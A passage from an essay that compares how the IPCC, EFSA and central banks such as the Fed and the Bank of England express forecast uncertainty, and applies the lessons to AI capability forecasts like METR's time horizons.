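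EFSA's panels can be less precise in practice than its principles suggest. For *Welfare of broilers on farm*, an assessment of chickens kept for meat, each expert chose one of three ranges for each summary conclusion: 50% to 100%, 66% to 100% or 90% to 100%. The experts then explained their choices to each other and agreed on a range. This method discards a lot of information, but an AI panel could use it in an afternoon.

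### One AI forecast under both sets of rules

An IPCC author team assessing the forecast that AI systems will reach a 50% time horizon of 192 hours by June 2028 would begin with the evidence. METR has measured time horizons for years, but its test suite has few long tasks, and estimates of the doubling time range from about three to seven months. Most AI forecasters also rely on METR's trend line, so their agreement adds less support than independent evidence would. The team might rate the evidence as medium and the agreement as low.

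EFSA's experts would first define the question. METR can't measure a 192-hour horizon with its present tasks, but EFSA accepts a definition based on a study that nobody could afford to run. The experts might imagine a very large set of software tasks that each take a new hire 192 hours, with cheating counted as failure. They would then give a range of probabilities, such as the 37% to 79% calculated earlier from a forecaster's doubts about the trend.

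That range might depend on the assumption that no government stops companies from training larger models. Under EFSA's rules, the experts can state this assumption without estimating how likely it is to hold. But if they want to call a ban "unlikely", they have to include the chance of a ban in the range. If they give a ban a 10% chance and think it would rule out a 192-hour horizon by the deadline, the range becomes 33% to 71% (0.9 × 0.37 and 0.9 × 0.79).

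| | IPCC rules | EFSA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Longer tasks than in February 2026 (high confidence) | Longer tasks than in February 2026 (99–100% probability) |
| Size | 192 to 7,700 hours if the doubling time stays between three and seven months; low confidence that it will | 33–71% probability of at least 192 hours |
| What readers learn about the evidence | Medium evidence, low agreement | A list of the uncertainties and how the experts judged them |
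| What stays in words | The chance of reaching 192 hours | Anything the experts could not include, with the assumption they made about it |

**The ratings and probabilities in the table are illustrations.**

The two approaches differ when the experts have a rough opinion but weak evidence. The IPCC team leaves the probability out, while EFSA's experts widen the range. The £10 million precaution is worth buying if the probability is above 20%. EFSA's whole range is above 20%, so its version is clearly better for an agency considering that purchase, while the IPCC's version would leave the agency to guess. If the precaution cost £30 million, neither version would be enough to decide whether to buy it.

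Someone who sees only EFSA's "33–71%" can't tell that it came from a few people's judgement. A reader of the IPCC's version would at least know that the evidence was medium and the agreement low. An AI assessment body could avoid the weaknesses of both versions by printing the range with the evidence and agreement ratings beside it.

The bodies also treat ranges differently. IPCC authors may give a range for a quantity with only a confidence level attached, but EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a range without a stated probability as lacking "a defined meaning".

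### The ice that was left out

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, compared with the end of the 20th century. The IPCC's *Projected climate change and its impacts* labels this a "Model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Scientists had observed that glaciers at the edges of Greenland and Antarctica were sliding into the sea faster, partly because floating ice that had held them back was breaking up, but their models could not reproduce this.

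RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, breaks down the central estimate for the scenario with the most warming:

| Source of sea level rise | Centimetres by 2095 |
|---|---|
| Expansion of warmer water | 28 |
| Glaciers outside Greenland and Antarctica | 12 |
| Melting minus snowfall on the two ice sheets | −3 |
| Faster ice flow, kept at its rate of 1993–2003 | 3 |
| Total | 40 |

The last item means that the IPCC had included some ice flow, by assuming that the recent acceleration would continue to add water at the same rate for the rest of the century. In the accompanying text, it said that ice flow could add another 10 to 20 centimetres if it grew in step with temperature. It could not exclude a larger contribution, and said it understood the process too poorly to give a likelihood, a best estimate or an upper bound.

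Many journalists reported the new upper limit of 59 centimetres for sea-level rise as good news, because it was a third lower than the 88 centimetres in the IPCC's 2001 report. But the 88 included 18 centimetres for uncertainty about the ice sheets, which the new figure left out. The 2001 projection also ran about five years longer, which added 5 centimetres, and used a wider uncertainty range, which added another 3. Without these differences, the 2001 upper limit would have been 62 centimetres.

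Scientists had become less sure about the ice sheets. In 2001 the IPCC had considered it very unlikely that a rapid ice sheet response would speed up sea level rise in the 21st century, but new observations had reopened the question. The upper limit fell because the IPCC had moved this growing uncertainty from the table to the text.

A member of the German delegation that helped approve the report's summary wrote the RealClimate post. The delegation had proposed taking ice flow out of the table and discussing it only in the text. This would have lowered the range slightly but made clear what it covered. The proposal found no support, and one reason the IPCC's authors gave was that they could not recalculate the numbers quickly.

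An AI projection can easily have the same fault. AI tools may already be speeding up AI research a little. If so, METR's recent doubling time includes some of this effect, and a projection with a constant doubling time keeps the effect at roughly its present strength and leaves out any increase, as the IPCC did with the ice. An assessor who writes "if the trend continues" should say whether that includes AI systems taking over more of the research.

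RealClimate found two further gaps. The sea level range did not cover the highest temperatures in the same report, and including them might have added about 15 centimetres. The models also gave a rise of 1.2 millimetres a year for 1961 to 2003, but the measured rise was 1.8. The IPCC published this comparison in the full report but left it out of the summary, although a model's failure to reproduce the past is one of the few warnings untrained readers can understand. Given all this, RealClimate thought that a rise of more than a metre could not be ruled out.

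### Do readers notice the caveat?

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that seeking consensus leads the IPCC to concentrate on the expected outcome, and that policymakers then become attached to that number. They thought governments now needed to hear about the more extreme possibilities, which consensus tends to play down.

According to excerpts published by the environmental news site Grist, they also pointed out that, as alternatives to its models, the IPCC could have extrapolated from observations or asked ice experts for their own estimates in a structured way. They cited the ozone layer as a precedent. From 1974, scientists projected its decline with models that left out certain chemical reactions, and assessments generally played down the omission. In 1985, researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the missing reactions turned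 out to explain it.

Susan Solomon had co-chaired the part of the IPCC responsible for the report. In *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), she and her colleagues replied that the criticism was misleading and pointed to the summary's passages about ice flow. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered in *Response* (2008) that "Numbers are powerful, grabbing the readers' attention, whereas qualifications are often ignored." People constantly quoted the 59 centimetres without the qualification.

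Solomon and her colleagues were right about what the summary contained, and the column heading was accurate. But Oppenheimer and colleagues had better evidence about what happened next, because the misleading news stories had already appeared. Readers could see from the heading that something was missing, but not how much it might matter. "18 to 59 cm, or up to about 80 cm if ice flow grows with warming, and possibly more" would have been nearly as short and much harder to misquote.

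### A dashed line for the worst case

For very high emissions, the IPCC's 2021 report gave a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, compared with 1995–2014. On the same graph, it drew a dashed line approaching two metres to show what could happen if the ice sheets became unstable. The IPCC could not rule this out, but it had low confidence in projections of the process, so it kept the line outside the likely range.

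The graph now included the caveat, with its own number, so a journalist who copied the graph would also copy the warning. An engineer designing a coastal power station could test the plan against two metres, while someone planning a car park might reasonably use the likely range.

The IPCC called this a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, but its glossary applies that phrase to outcomes whose probability is either low or "not well known". A town that would pay for a sea wall at a 5% chance but not at 0.1% can't tell from the label which probability applies. EFSA would not have allowed its experts to call the outcome unlikely without giving at least a rough probability.

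AI assessors could still borrow the dashed line. A chart of time horizons might show the range for doubling times of three to seven months, with a separate dashed line for the case in which AI systems automate AI research. If the assessors haven't assessed the probability of that case, they should label the line "probability not assessed" rather than "low likelihood".

### Climate models that ran too hot

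For the 2021 report, the IPCC also had to deal with models whose results it didn't believe. Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Estimates from the newest models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C. The IPCC judged from physics, the warming measured so far and the climates of the distant past that it was very likely between 2 and 5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, which meant that several models were too sensitive.

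In earlier reports, the IPCC largely relied on the average and spread of the models, weighting each model equally. A few extreme models can distort such an average. If five models give 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5 and 5.5°C, their mean is 3.5°C, but it falls to 3°C without the last one. In 2021 the IPCC instead constrained its temperature projections with observed warming and its own estimate of climate sensitivity, so the models that projected the most warming had much less influence.

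In *Nature* in 2022, Zeke Hausfather and four colleagues warned that many other researchers were still using the plain average. They suggested leaving out models with implausible sensitivity, or reporting effects at a given level of warming, such as 2°C, instead of in a given year. A model that warms too quickly may still correctly show how 2°C of warming affects rainfall.

The second remedy suits AI well. Forecasters who disagree about when AI systems will do month-long projects might agree more about what would happen to software jobs once AI could do such projects. A panel could publish the effects of each level of capability separately from the dates, so that a mistake about the pace of progress would not invalidate the rest of the report. Agreement about the effects may still be limited, because the economists and AI researchers in the UN panel's survey disagreed mainly about the effects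 at a given speed of progress.

The first remedy is much harder to apply to AI forecasts. Climate scientists could reject a sensitivity of 5.6°C because they had evidence from outside the models. An AI assessor who finds the superexponential curve implausible has mostly her intuition and the same short series of measurements that the curve is based on. She can run each curve backwards, as titotal did, and reject the ones that don't fit, but several very different curves will usually remain.

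### Central banks without a forecast

Central banks have had to make the same choice at much shorter notice. US Federal Reserve policymakers publish projections for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates four times a year. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, they published none. The chair, Jerome Powell, said that the outlook depended on the course of the virus, which nobody could know, and that forecasts would not have been useful. The Fed was still able to act without them, and cut interest rates almost to zero at the same meeting.

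The Fed resumed its projections in June 2020. The median policymaker expected unemployment of 9.3% at the end of the year, but it was below 7%. Even after the three-month delay, the Fed's projection was a poor guide, only slightly closer than the 3.5% it had projected in December 2019, before the pandemic.

Leaving out the numbers was reasonable in March because the Fed announced the omission, gave the reason and published projections at the next opportunity. METR lists the models that have no time horizon but doesn't give a reason for each one. An AI body that drops a projection for a year should also say what it would need to see before publishing one again, because uncertainty about AI in 2035 may not shrink in three months as much as uncertainty about a virus can.

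The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecasts as fan charts in 1996. After inflation rose far above its forecasts in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods. His 2024 report recommended replacing the fan charts with alternative scenarios, published beside the central forecast. He found that the charts had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not explain more directly, and received little public attention.

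The Bank began to move in this direction. In late 2024 its policymakers discussed three cases for how long high inflation might persist. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios alongside its central forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

Bernanke's criticism doesn't show that scenarios are generally better than probabilities. He kept the central forecast, so readers of his scenarios would still know roughly what the Bank expected, whereas readers of the OECD's four AI scenarios don't know roughly what the OECD expects. Readers can also check a fan chart's probabilities against later inflation, as with any numerical forecast.

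The Bank of Canada went further in April 2025, replacing its usual central forecast with two scenarios because it could not tell which tariffs the United States would impose. In the first, negotiators removed most of the tariffs, growth weakened for a while and inflation stayed close to the 2% target. In the second, a long trade war pushed Canada into a recession and inflation rose above 3% in 2026. The Bank gave no probabilities and stressed that other outcomes were possible. It returned to a central forecast by October 2025.

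These scenarios worked better than most AI scenarios could. They differed mainly in American trade policy, which everybody could follow in the news. Each gave figures for growth and inflation, and the Bank's economists had models that could estimate a tariff's effect on both. The Government Office for Science's AI scenarios differ in six uncertainties at once, so a reader who sees one resolved still won't know which scenario is happening.

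### What AI assessors lack

Climate scientists can often set limits that don't depend on a trend. RealClimate notes, for example, that the glaciers outside Greenland and Antarctica contain only enough ice to raise the sea by 15 to 37 centimetres, however fast they melt. AI assessors have a few limits of this kind for inputs, such as the number of chips that factories can make in a year, but none for the length of task an AI system could do. A panel that gave ranges like the IPCC's without similar physics behind them would make AI forecasts look more reliable than they are.

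Central banks quickly build up a record of forecast errors to learn from. A bank that forecasts inflation every quarter for a year ahead has about 40 results after a decade, although the periods covered by consecutive forecasts overlap. An annual AI report would need 40 years to collect as many, and AI systems would have changed radically by then. The OBR and the Bank of England can base the width of a fan chart on their past errors, but an AI body would have almost no past errors to use.

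Forecasts of benchmark scores are an exception, because many of them resolve within a year. An assessor could record how accurate those forecasts were and use that record to set the width of next year's ranges, as a central bank does. The record would be much less useful for forecasts of employment or catastrophic risk, where AI assessors have neither the physics that climate scientists rely on nor the quarterly results that central banks have.
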